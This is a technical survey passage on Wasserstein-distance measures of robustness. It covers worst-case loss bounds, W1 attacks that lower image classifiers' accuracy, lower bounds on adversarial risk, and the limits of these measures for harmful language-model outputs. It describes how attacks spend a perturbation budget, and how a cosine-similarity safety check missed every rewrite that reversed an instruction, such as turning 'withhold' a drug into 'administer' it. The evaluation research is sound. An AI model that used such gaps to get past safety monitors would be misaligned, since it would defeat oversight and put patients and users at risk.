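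Gao and colleagues replace $L$ with a quantity that depends on where the data are. For W1 it is

$$V = \sup_{z \text{ in the data}}\;\sup_{z'\ne z}\; \frac{\max\big(0,\ \ell(z') - \ell(z)\big)}{d(z', z)},$$

the best return per unit of distance on any move that starts at a data point. At a price of $V$ no move is profitable, so the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus $V\rho$. In Le and colleagues' example $V$ is 1/2, which gives the exact answer. In the two-point example $V$ is also 1/2, and the bound is exact until the radius reaches 1 and the points at 2 run out. At a radius of 1.5 it gives 0.75, compared with a true value of 0.625. Gao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the increase is also at least some fraction of $V\rho$. A model with a low worst-case loss therefore cannot have a very large $V$.

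For smooth losses and a small $W_2$ radius $\rho$, the worst-case expected loss exceeds the original expected loss by approximately $\rho$ times the root-mean-square length of the loss gradient at the data. A $W_2$ ball therefore penalizes typical slopes, while a $W_1$ ball penalizes the largest rise in loss per unit distance moved from any data point.

### Upper and lower bounds for networks

Le and colleagues bound the worst-case loss of a ReLU network from both sides:

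$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + l\rho \;\le\; \sup_{W_1(Q',Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + L\rho.$$

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, each with a particular set of active units. Within each region, the label scores are linear functions of the input, with slopes given by a matrix $J$. For Euclidean distance and the cross-entropy loss, $L$ is $\sqrt2$ times the largest singular value of $J$ over all regions. Using the slopes of the whole network avoids the usual overestimate from multiplying the constants of separate layers.

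The lower constant $l$ is the fastest rate at which a wrong label's score can gain on the right label's score along a direction in which a region extends forever. The proof again moves a tiny share of one data point very far away, where cross-entropy grows almost in proportion to the gap between the scores. The two constants agree if the steepest region extends forever in its steepest direction. Le and colleagues give an example where the bounds meet, using a classifier with two inputs, two labels and eight hidden units. Checking every region of a large network is impractical, so they also give a weaker lower bound that uses only the regions around the data points.

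The lower bound needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values cannot, so for image classifiers only the upper bound is a guarantee.

The paper states a similar pair of bounds for networks with smooth activations, where $l$ comes from the steepest slope at any input. The upper bound holds, but the lower one is false as stated, because a smooth network can be steep at one point and flat further out. For example, a network with one input $x$ and two labels can have scores $\tanh x$ and $-\tanh x$. The gap between the scores has slope 2 at $x = 0$, so $l = 2$, and at a radius of 2 the lower bound would make the worst-case loss at least 4. But the scores stay between −1 and 1, so the cross-entropy loss cannot exceed $\log(1 + e^2) \approx 2.13$.

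### How far the data must move

One can also choose an unacceptable level of average loss and find the smallest shift in the data that produces it. In the two-point example, an average loss of 0.25 requires a radius of 0.5, and a loss of 0.625 requires 1.5. A larger minimum shift means a more stable model, and nobody has to choose a radius in advance. The Lipschitz bound gives a quick lower limit on this shift, since the average loss cannot reach $r$ until the data have moved at least $(r - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell])/L$.

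In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a stability score. Their adversary can move data points, with a penalty of $\theta_1$ times the squared distance, or give some points more weight than others, with a penalty controlled by $\theta_2$. Reweighting represents a change in the mix of people a model serves. Setting either parameter to infinity rules out the corresponding change. The score is therefore not a W1 distance, and it depends on how the tester sets $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

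Suppose the loss counts errors and the adversary can only move points. Each point the model labels correctly has a smallest move that would make the model mislabel it. The adversary makes these moves in order of size, smallest first, until the error rate reaches the chosen level.

Blanchet and colleagues tested small neural networks that predict income, health insurance coverage and death from COVID-19. They compared ordinary training with Sinha and colleagues' method and with a reweighting method, which gives more weight to examples with high loss. Both alternatives were more stable than ordinary training on the income data. Sinha and colleagues' method did best when the adversary mainly moved points, while the reweighting method did best when the adversary mainly reweighted them, a difference that a single score for "stability under data shift" would not have shown.

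They also let the adversary change one feature at a time and measured how much change raised the error rate to 40%. Two income models, with accuracies of 82% and 83%, were unusually sensitive to the feature that marks a person as American Indian. The neural network's lowest accuracy for any racial group was 72%. Adversarial training on the American Indian feature alone improved the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial features. But the score treats such yes-or-no features as continuous, so it can count shifts to fractional values that no real record contains.

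A related stress test fixes a property of the data instead of a level of loss. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) look for the distribution that is closest to the original in $W_2$ among those with a chosen average for some feature, such as age. The solution moves every point by the same amount, because equal moves have the lowest mean square for a given average. $W_1$ would not give a unique solution, since all sets of moves in the right direction with the same average give the same $W_1$ distance.

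Monteiro and Loubes trained several models on four-fifths of a set of 48,842 census records. They applied such shifts to the remaining fifth and tracked the share of people whom each model predicted to have a high income. Raising the average capital gain brought the rates of high-income predictions for women and men closer together, although the shift did not depend on gender. Monteiro and Loubes warn that someone could use this to make an unfair model look fair. The test shows how sensitive the predictions are, but it cannot measure their accuracy, because nobody knows the true income of a person whose age or capital gain has been altered.

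### Learning a robust classifier from a sample

A developer has only a sample from the true distribution, so a classifier that is as robust as possible on the sample may be less robust on new data. In September 2026, Kim and Kwon bounded this loss of robustness by a W1 distance. The distance in their theorem measures sampling error, not the strength of the attack.

Their adversary pays a cost $c(x,x')$ to move an input, such as $(\|x - x'\|/\alpha)^p$ with $p > 1$, and gains the probability that the classifier gives a wrong label. Let $Q_n$ be a sample of $n$ points from $Q$, let $f_n$ be the most robust classifier on $Q_n$, and let $f^*$ be the most robust on $Q$. Then

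$$R^{\text{adv}}(f_n) - R^{\text{adv}}(f^*) \;\le\; 2\max(2, L_c)\, W_1(Q, Q_n),$$

where $R^{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's best average gain minus its costs on the true distribution, and $L_c$ depends on the cost. The ground metric is the distance between inputs, plus 1 if the labels differ.

The proof uses the penalized attack again. The adversary can gain at most 1 from any point, so it never moves a point when the transport cost exceeds 1. With the example cost, it therefore never moves a point further than $\alpha$, and within that distance the cost has a slope of at most $p/\alpha$. This makes the value of the best attack a Lipschitz function of the data point, so its averages over the sample and the true distribution differ by at most a constant times the W1 distance between them. The proof applies this bound once to $f_n$ and once to $f^*$, which gives the factor of 2. On the sample,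 $f_n$ is at least as robust as $f^*$ by definition.

The bound shrinks at the same rate as the W1 distance between a sample of $n$ inputs and the distribution it was drawn from. For inputs with $k \ge 3$ dimensions, that rate is $n^{-1/k}$. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures of 3,072 pixel values each, $n^{-1/k}$ is 0.996. If the pictures really occupy about 20 dimensions, it is 0.58, and halving it would take about a million times as many pictures.

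The constants weaken the bound further. With $p = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, $L_c$ is 4, so the bound is $8\,W_1(Q, Q_n)$. Stanczuk and colleagues measured a $W_1$ of 41.21 between two sets of CIFAR-10 pictures. By the triangle inequality, at least one set was more than 20 from the true distribution, so its bound would be above 160, although the excess risk can never exceed 1. The theorem also concerns the best possible classifier, which a trained network only approximates.

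Kim and Kwon had to exclude the usual hard limit, under which the adversary can move an input by up to $\alpha$ without penalty but no further. They give an example with three equally common labels, each with a single possible input: $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical changes, and $\alpha = 1$. The adversary can move all three inputs to $(0,0)$, where any classifier is wrong at least two-thirds of the time. If the third input is slightly further left, the adversary can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the lowest possible error rate drops to one-third. This shift in the data can be arbitrarily small in W1, so no constant times W1 can bound the change in risk.

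## Average movement versus largest movement

Most robustness tests set a hard limit on the largest movement, a case that Kim and Kwon had to exclude. A W1 ball limits only the average movement, so it includes attacks that the usual tests leave out.

### From W1 to W∞

Both kinds of limit come from one family of distances. For $p \ge 1$,

$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\big[d(X,Y)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

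A higher power gives long moves more weight. As $p$ grows, $W_p$ approaches

$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)} \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi} d(X,Y),$$

where the essential supremum is the length of the longest move in the plan, ignoring moves with probability zero. For the severity scores, the distances from the clean distribution P are:

| Shift from P | W1 | W2 | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
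| A: 3 with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 |
| B: 10 with probability 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.58 | 8 |
| C: always 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Shift B moves a fifth of the probability by 8, so $W_p = 8 \times 0.2^{1/p}$, which rises from 1.6 at $p = 1$ towards 8 as $p$ increases. Shift C moves all the probability by the same distance, so $W_p$ is the same for every $p$.

For any transport plan, the $p$-th power mean of the distances never decreases as $p$ increases, and it never exceeds the longest distance. So $W_1 \le W_p \le W_\infty$, and for a given radius, the $W_\infty$ ball lies inside the $W_p$ ball, which lies inside the $W_1$ ball. With a radius of 2, the $W_1$ ball around $P$ contains all three shifts, but the $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ balls exclude B.

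W∞ measures the largest movement rather than the average, so Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality does not apply to it. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) instead describes W∞ in terms of events. It is the smallest $\delta$ for which every event $S$ satisfies $\mu(S) \le \nu(S^\delta)$, where $S^\delta$ contains all outcomes within $\delta$ of $S$. For example, if an attack shifts the distribution of severity scores by at most 0.5 in W∞, the probability of a score of 8 or more under attack is at most the probability of a score of 7.5 or more without the attack.

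### Per-input attacks are W∞ attacks

Suppose an adversary moves every input by at most $\alpha$ and leaves the labels unchanged. Pairing each input with its moved version gives a transport plan whose longest move is at most $\alpha$, so the new data distribution lies in the W∞ ball of radius $\alpha$ around the original. Conversely, every distribution in this ball has a plan with no move longer than $\alpha$, which the adversary can carry out by moving each input at random in the proportions the plan gives. The worst-case average loss is therefore the same for the per-input attack and the W∞ ball, as Pydi and Jog proved.

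The proof uses the probability of the set of inputs that an adversary can push into a classifier's decision region. That set may not have a probability, even when the region itself does. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog fixed this by assigning probabilities to a slightly larger collection of sets. The two risks then agree for every classifier whose decision region is a Borel set, which covers any region likely to arise in practice.

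### Spending an average budget

An attack with an average budget can change some inputs by less than the budget and others by more. Suppose a test set contains four correctly labelled pictures. The smallest changes per pixel that would make the model mislabel them are 4, 12, 20 and 60 steps, where a step is 1/255 of the pixel range. The budget is 8 steps.

A per-input attack fools the model only on the first picture, so accuracy falls to 75%. A W1 attack can move the pictures a total of 4 × 8 = 32 steps. It uses 4 on the first picture and 12 on the second, which leaves 16 of the 20 steps needed for the third. The adversary can therefore alter the third picture 80% of the time, and accuracy falls to (0.2 + 1)/4 = 30%. Under W2, the adversary has 4 × 64 = 256 squared steps. The first two pictures use 16 and 144, which leaves 96 of the 400 needed for the third. The adversary can therefore alter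 the third picture 24% of the time, and accuracy falls to 44%.

The optimal attack starts with the picture that needs the fewest steps to be mislabelled, because every mislabelled picture counts the same. On a larger test set, an adversary with a W1 budget of 8 steps could also leave nine pictures in ten untouched and move the rest by 80 steps each.

### Attacks on trained classifiers

The hard part in practice is finding how far each picture is from an error. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, do this with a search that starts from each correctly labelled picture. The search follows a separate path for each of the highest-scoring wrong labels (three of them for CIFAR-10), moving in the direction that raises that label's score fastest relative to the right one. When the prediction changes, it repeatedly halves the last step to locate the boundary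 more precisely. It keeps the closest error it finds.

A linear program then determines how much of each picture's probability to move. With $N$ pictures, some optimal solution has at most $N + 1$ destinations, so the attack needs to split the probability of at most one picture between its original and altered versions. Le and colleagues compare the result with AutoAttack, the set of four per-input attacks that RobustBench runs. The first two rows below come from an earlier version of their attack. Swin-L is a transformer for images, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

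| Model | Budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | W1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading CIFAR-10 model | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 32.90% |
| Swin-L on ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 17.96% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 12.89% |

Across ten CIFAR-10 models, average accuracy was 17.97% under the newer W1 attack and 29.52% under its W2 version. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower, because the search can miss misclassified inputs that are closer to the original.

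The attack maximizes the error rate rather than a training loss such as cross-entropy, because the two can rank models differently. Suppose there are ten labels, and one model always gives the right label a probability of 0.2 and each wrong label about 0.09. This model is always right, and its cross-entropy loss is 1.61. Another model always gives the right label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, so it is always wrong, but its loss is 0.80. No attack changes either model's output, so the ranking is the same at every radius. Le and colleagues proved that a loss is guaranteed to rank models by their error rate under attack only if it is a positive multiple of the error count plus a number that depends on the true label. A bound on worst-case cross-entropy therefore does not show which of two models labels more attacked pictures correctly.

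In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, He and colleagues attacked leading RobustBench models under a W2 limit. Each step of their attack moves a picture by a distance proportional to the length of its loss gradient, so the pictures whose loss rises fastest move furthest. At 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack and 45.46% under the W2 attack.

The choice of loss strongly affected that result. With cross-entropy, the W2 attack left accuracy at 61.32%, which is higher than under AutoAttack even though the W2 adversary is stronger. Bai and colleagues argue that an effective attack should not use its budget on pictures that the model already mislabels, so they switched to a loss that is zero for those pictures. Accuracy also depends on how the attack divides the budget. Three attacks on the ResNet-18 in the table used the same W2 radius. Bai and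 colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 46.71%. When Le and colleagues reused its altered pictures but chose the weights by linear programming, with extra candidates from a larger budget and from bisection, accuracy fell to 31.42%. Le and colleagues' own search reduced it to 25.19%.

### Equal budgets, different threats

In the earlier version of their paper, Le and colleagues concluded that the usual benchmarks overestimate robustness. That conclusion is fair if the expected attacker controls many inputs, can choose which ones to alter, and is limited only by the total amount of alteration. A model with 73.71% accuracy on the leaderboard could do far worse against such an attacker.

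A budget of 8/255 is meant to represent changes that a person would not notice, and the W1 attack exceeds it on some pictures. Its search takes up to 16 steps, each a quarter of the budget, so it can change a pixel by as much as 32/255, an eighth of the full range. A per-input attack with a limit of 32/255 could make all the same changes and would do at least as much damage. The leaderboard figure does not cover changes that large, so the W1 result does not contradict it. The search algorithm as printed has no step that keeps pixel values within their valid range, so some of the altered inputs may not be real pictures.

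Giving both adversaries the same radius also makes the comparison lopsided. If the average movement is at most $\rho$, at most a fraction $\rho/\alpha$ of the probability can move further than $\alpha$, since otherwise those moves alone would push the average above $\rho$. A per-input attack with budget $\alpha$ could have made all the other moves. So

$$\text{error rate under a W1 attack of radius } \rho \;\le\; R^{\text{adv}}(h;\alpha) + \frac{\rho}{\alpha}.$$

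When $\rho = \alpha$, the last term is 1 and the bound is useless. When $\rho = \alpha/10$, the W1 attack can push accuracy at most 10 percentage points below the per-input figure. If 73.71% were the leading CIFAR-10 model's exact accuracy against per-input attacks of 8/255, no W1 attack with an average budget of 0.8/255 could bring it below 63.71%. A tester who uses W1 therefore has to justify the radius separately rather than copy it from a per-input benchmark.

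### The lowest achievable adversarial risk

A different transport cost gives the unavoidable error under a per-input attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call two examples with different labels "adversarially indistinguishable" if the adversary can turn both into the same input. With a norm budget of $\alpha$, these are the pairs at most $2\alpha$ apart, because the adversary can move both examples to their midpoint. Any classifier then gets at least one of the two wrong.

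Suppose there are two equally common labels, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the distributions of their inputs. Charge 1 for pairing inputs more than $2\alpha$ apart and nothing for closer pairs:

$$D_\alpha(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)} \Pr_{(X,X')\sim\pi}\big(\|X - X'\| > 2\alpha\big).$$

The lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve is then

$$\min_h R^{\text{adv}}(h;\alpha) = \tfrac12\big(1 - D_\alpha(\mu,\nu)\big).$$

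The risk cannot be lower because the best plan matches a fraction $1 - D_\alpha$ of the two distributions in indistinguishable pairs, and any classifier gets at least one input in each pair wrong. Proving that some classifier achieves this value requires a duality argument. For finitely many inputs, Bhagoji and colleagues note that the result is essentially the König-Egerváry theorem, which concerns the largest number of pairs that can be matched in a network. Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof of the general case for classifiers with closed decision regions, and later extended the formula to labels that are not equally common. When $\alpha = 0$, $D_\alpha$ is total variation, and the formula gives the lowest possible error rate without an attack.

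For example, suppose inputs with the first label are equally likely to be at 0 or 5, and inputs with the second label are equally likely to be at 1 or 8. The closest pairs are 0 and 1, which are 1 apart, and 5 and 8, which are 3 apart.

| Per-input budget $\alpha$ | Pairs matched at no cost | $D_\alpha$ | Lowest adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to just below 1.5 | 0 with 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
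| 1.5 or more | 0 with 1, and 5 with 8 | 0 | 1/2 |

At $\alpha = 1$, a classifier achieves the minimum by giving the second label to every input above 6.5 and the first label to everything else. It always misclassifies the input at 1, which makes up a quarter of the data, but no permitted move makes it misclassify the others.

An attack that limits only the average movement does twice as much damage with the same budget. The adversary moves the inputs at 0 and 1 to 0.5, and the inputs at 5 and 8 to 6.5. Each label's inputs move 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1. The two labels now have identical input distributions, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The per-input adversary needs a budget of 1.5 to do this, half the W∞ distance between the labels. Pydi and Jog proved that half the W∞ distance is the threshold in general for data on a bounded range.

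They make the same comparison with one label spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and the other always at 0. At a budget of 3/8, the lowest risk is 3/8 under a per-input attack and 1/2 under a W1 attack. (Their paper gives the budget as 3/4, but at that budget their own theorem gives 1/2 for both.)

The ordinary W1 distance between the labels also gives a lower bound on the risk under a per-input attack, $\tfrac12\big(1 - W_1(\mu,\nu)/2\alpha\big)$. This holds because the share of pairs more than $2\alpha$ apart is at most the average distance over all pairs divided by $2\alpha$. The bound can be weak. In the example with four inputs, W1 is 2, so the bound at $\alpha = 1$ is 0, while the true minimum risk is 1/4.

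Bhagoji and colleagues also solved a case with continuous inputs, where each input is $\mathbf{m}$ or $-\mathbf{m}$, depending on its label, plus standard Gaussian noise in every coordinate. Under a Euclidean budget of $\alpha \le \|\mathbf{m}\|$, the lowest risk is $\Phi(\alpha - \|\mathbf{m}\|)$. If $\|\mathbf{m}\| = 2$, this is 2.3% without an attack and 15.9% at $\alpha = 1$. If the budget limits the change in each coordinate instead, the adversary can erase the difference between the labels in every coordinate where $\mathbf{m}$ is no larger than $\alpha$. The most robust classifier ignores those coordinates, which can make it less accurate on clean inputs, where they would help.

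To see whether unavoidable confusion explains the errors of real models, they took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three collections, including the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST. They marked every pair of images within $2\alpha$ of each other and used a matching algorithm to find the lowest possible risk on those images. Adversarially trained networks had a higher risk, and the gap widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. When they limited the change to each pixel instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change, the classes were so far apart that the minimum was of little interest.

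These results suggest that better classifiers are possible for the sampled images, but they are weaker evidence about new images. As with W1, sampling makes two distributions look further apart than they are, because the sample leaves out most of the images that could be confused with a given image. The computed minimum is therefore too low on average.

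## What a small Wasserstein shift does not guarantee

If an attack shifts a model's output distribution by only a small W1 distance, the average of any quantity that varies gradually with the output changes little. But people who ask whether a model is robust often want to know how likely a harmful answer is, which a small W1 distance limits only loosely, or whether the answers are right, which it can't show without a separate measure of accuracy.

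### The probability of a harmful answer

"This answer is harmful" is a yes-or-no event, like the severity alarm that an attack with a W1 of 0.02 could set off. Its indicator function is 1 on harmful answers and 0 on all others, so on a continuous scale it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Replacing the jump with a ramp gives a weaker guarantee. Let $S$ be the set of harmful outcomes and $d(y,S)$ the distance from $y$ to the nearest of them. For any $t > 0$, the function

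$$f_t(y) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - d(y,S)/t\big)$$

is 1 on $S$, falls steadily outside it and reaches 0 at distance $t$. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/t$, and it is never below the indicator of $S$. If $\mu$ is the clean output distribution and $\nu$ the attacked one, duality gives

$$\nu(S) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\nu[f_t] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[f_t] + \frac{W_1(\mu,\nu)}{t} \;\le\; \Pr_{Y\sim\mu}\big(d(Y,S) < t\big) + \frac{W_1(\mu,\nu)}{t}.$$

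The probability of harm after the attack is at most the clean probability of an answer within distance $t$ of a harmful one, plus $W_1/t$. Gibbs and Su prove a version of this bound with couplings. By Markov's inequality, at most $W_1/t$ of the probability can move a distance of $t$ or more, and an answer that becomes harmful after a shorter move must have started within $t$ of a harmful one. Gibbs and Su set $t = \sqrt{W_1}$, which equates a distance with a probability and so depends on the units. Choosing the $t$ that gives the lowest bound is better.

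In the severity example, suppose a score of 9 or more is harmful. The clean distribution P always gives 2, which is 7 away from the nearest harmful score. With $t = 7$ the first term is zero, so a W1 of 1.6 limits the probability of a harmful score to at most 1.6/7 = 0.229. This limit can't be lowered, because moving that much probability from 2 to 9 gives a W1 of exactly 1.6. The rule for total variation is simpler, since the probability of any event rises by at most the total variation.

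| Shift from P | Probability of 9 or more | Limit from W1 | Limit from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 with probability 0.2 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.2 |
| B: 10 with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.229 | 0.2 |
| C: always 3.6 | 0 | 0.229 | 1 |

W1 gives the tighter limit for A and C, and total variation gives the tighter limit for B. When every clean answer is the same distance from harm, the W1 limit is tighter if that distance exceeds $W_1/\mathrm{TV}$, the average length of a move. This average is 1 for A, 8 for B and 1.6 for C. If harm began at a score of 3, which is 1 away from the clean answer, the W1 limits for B and C would be above 1 and therefore useless, but the total variation limit for B would still be 0.2.

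Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved that the best ramp gives the exact worst case. If $S$ is closed, the largest probability of harm under any distribution within a W1 of $\rho$ from $\mu$ is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\mu}\big[\max(0,\,1 - \lambda\, d(Y,S))\big]\Big\},$$

and $\lambda = 1/t$ turns this expression into the ramp bound. When the clean distribution is continuous, the worst attack usually takes every answer within some distance $r$ of harm and moves it just far enough to be harmful.

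Suppose the clean scores are uniform between 0 and 10, so the probability of a score of 9 or more is 0.1. Raising every score between 8 and 9 to 9 doubles that probability, but the W1 distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.05. In this example, the increase in probability is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the W1 distance, so an attack with a quarter of the W1 distance can still cause half the increase.

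A limit on W∞ avoids the extra term, because no answer can then move further than the limit. Another remedy is to blur the threshold by adding noise to the scores. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) lists a theorem that W1 bounds the total variation between two distributions once smooth noise is added to both. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of any event changes by at most $W_1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. If the alarm adds noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to each score, an attack that moves scores from 3.49 to 3.51 changes the probability that the alarm sounds by at most 0.016. The noise also makes an alarm with a threshold of 3.5 miss a score of 4 about 16% of the time.

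Testers who can recognize harmful answers can also count them. If they find none in 3,000 independent answers to an attacked prompt, they can be 95% confident that the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is at most 0.1%. But attackers can query the model repeatedly. A distribution at a W1 distance of 0.07 from P can have a 1% probability of scoring 9 or more, and at that rate 100 queries produce at least one such score 63% of the time.

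### Stable answers that are wrong

A model that gives every incident report a score of 2 has zero shift under every attack, even on a report of an explosion that deserves a 10. W1 is also the same whether an attack moves the model's scores toward the true score or equally far away from it. The table shows the average distance between the model's score and the true score for three possible true scores.

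| True score | Error under P | Error under B | Error under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

B and C are both at a W1 distance of 1.6 from P. If the true score is 2, both edits increase the error, and if it is 10, both reduce the error. If it is 3.6, C eliminates the error and B increases it.

The remedy is to measure the clean error as well. Let $q$ be a reference distribution, which can be a single true score or the spread of scores that experts give. By the triangle inequality,

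$$W_1\big(m(x+\tau),\, q\big) \;\le\; W_1\big(m(x),\, q\big) + W_1\big(m(x),\, m(x+\tau)\big).$$

A small clean error and a small shift therefore guarantee a small error under attack. Nguyen and colleagues' targeted persuasion score also uses a reference distribution, but the tester chooses this target, and it need not be correct.

Pinot and colleagues' total variation bound $\varepsilon$ for classifiers likewise limits only the extra risk from perturbations. They also show that robustness helps a classifier generalize to new data. A robust classifier's risk on new data exceeds its training risk by at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{NK/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $K$ is the number of labels, and $N$ is the number of balls of radius $\alpha$ needed to cover the inputs. For images, $N$ can be so large that the bound is useless.

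Some edits should change a model's answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) argues that a reliable model must keep its answer when an edit preserves the meaning, and must refuse or flag a question that has no answer. Every model in its tests did poorly on questions with impossible premises, typically computing an answer anyway. If an edit makes a question impossible and the model's answer stays the same, W1 is zero even though the model has failed. Testers therefore need a second set of edits that should change a good model's output.

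A robustness score can leave out correctness even when the definition of robustness includes it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as preserving correct behavior under small, insignificant changes to the input, but its stability score measures how far the output distributions move, regardless of whether the answers are correct.

### Embeddings that miss a "not"

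For text, W1 can also be larger for a harmless rewording than for a reversal of meaning. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth scored the two equally.

One of the embedding models gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original sentence, and the negation 0.94. Suppose a language model always returns the original sentence, and the ground metric is the Euclidean distance between normalized embeddings. An attack that makes the model always return the paraphrase then shifts its output distribution by a W1 distance of 0.60, while one that makes it always return the negation shifts it by 0.35.

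Cao repeated the comparison on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated almost equivalent, a sentence's embedding was closer to its partner's than to its negation's 77% of the time. For pairs rated slightly lower (0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), the negation was closer in just over half of cases. A reversal of meaning can be even harder to detect in a long sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about Fulbright grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating it gave 0.98.

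Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, attributes much of the problem to how people write, since changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement can replace nearly all of its words. Frias audited a safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one with a similarity of 0.9608 that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness.

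Perturbation budgets have the same defect. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests cosine distances of 0.05 to 0.2 as budgets for paraphrases, while noting that the results depend on the embedding model. The reversed drug instruction is at a cosine distance of 0.039, which is within even the smallest of these budgets on that embedding, so a model that correctly changed its answer would seem unstable.

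Duality still holds in these cases, but harm has a large Lipschitz constant. Suppose withholding the drug has a harm of 0 and administering it has a harm of 1. The chord between the two instructions is 0.28, so the Lipschitz constant of harm is at least 3.6. The closest of the 56 rewrites had a similarity of 0.9997, or a chord of 0.024. If that change were equally harmful, the constant would be at least 41, and a W1 of 0.024 would allow the full harm. Testers can use known reversals in this way to find out how small W1 must be before it limits harm at all.

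Better embeddings help distinguish reversals from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher similarity 79% to 90% of the time. But a simple correction for shared words had a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on one set of texts and 0.533 on a separately written set, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These are small tests by one author, with ten pairs per condition in the main comparison.

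*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) further trains encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Cao instead leaves the encoder unchanged and reweights the dimensions of its embeddings. For each dimension $k$, the method computes $\bar v_k$, which is how much more that dimension contributes, on average, to a sentence's similarity with its paraphrase than to its similarity with its negation. The new weight is proportional to $e^{a\bar v_k}$, where $a$ sets the strength of the correction. Cao recommends these weights only for tasks where negation matters, because a search engine, for example, may need to find every document on a topic, whatever position each one takes.

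No single distance can therefore suit every use of a text. A distance that matched human judgments of meaning would have to specify which differences matter for which purpose, and working that out is most of the problem the distance was meant to solve. Edit distance has the same problem. A chain of one-word edits connects any two texts, so if no such edit changed the meaning, all texts would mean the same. Some one-word edits must change the meaning, and counting edits does not distinguish them from edits that preserve it. A formal proof of robustness needs an exact distance, so it cannot leave the choice of which differences matter to case-by-case judgment.

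However, a tester usually needs a distance for only one purpose. For medical advice, a doctor could sort answers by the treatment they recommend and set the distance between each pair of treatments. Rewordings would then be at distance 0 and the reversed drug instruction at distance 1. Sorting mistakes would introduce some error, but if no distance exceeds 1 and the sorter mislabels at most 3% of answers in each distribution, the resulting W1 is wrong by at most 0.06.

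### Diffusion purification and FID

Even with a reasonable ground metric, closeness between distributions might not predict robustness in practice. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this on a defence called diffusion purification, which passes each picture through a diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise step by step) before a classifier labels the result. One explanation for why this works is that purification brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones. If that were the main reason, closer distributions should go with higher accuracy under attack.

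Yuezhang and Wei measured closeness by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for image generators. The table compares the usual procedure, which adds noise and then removes it, with a version that skips adding the noise. The images are from CIFAR-10, and the attacks have a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

| Steps | FID, usual | Accuracy, usual | FID, removal only | Accuracy, removal only |
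|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.1% | 0.192 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.198 | 1.0% | 0.150 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.154 | 8.6% | 0.161 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.140 | 23.7% | 0.184 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.139 | 35.3% | 0.201 | 43.0% |

Under the usual procedure, FID falls as accuracy rises, which fits the explanation. With noise removal alone, however, FID rises after 20 steps while accuracy keeps improving. Accuracy is 1.0% in one case and 43.0% in another, although FID is about 0.20 in both. Yuezhang and Wei conclude that FID does not reliably indicate robustness.

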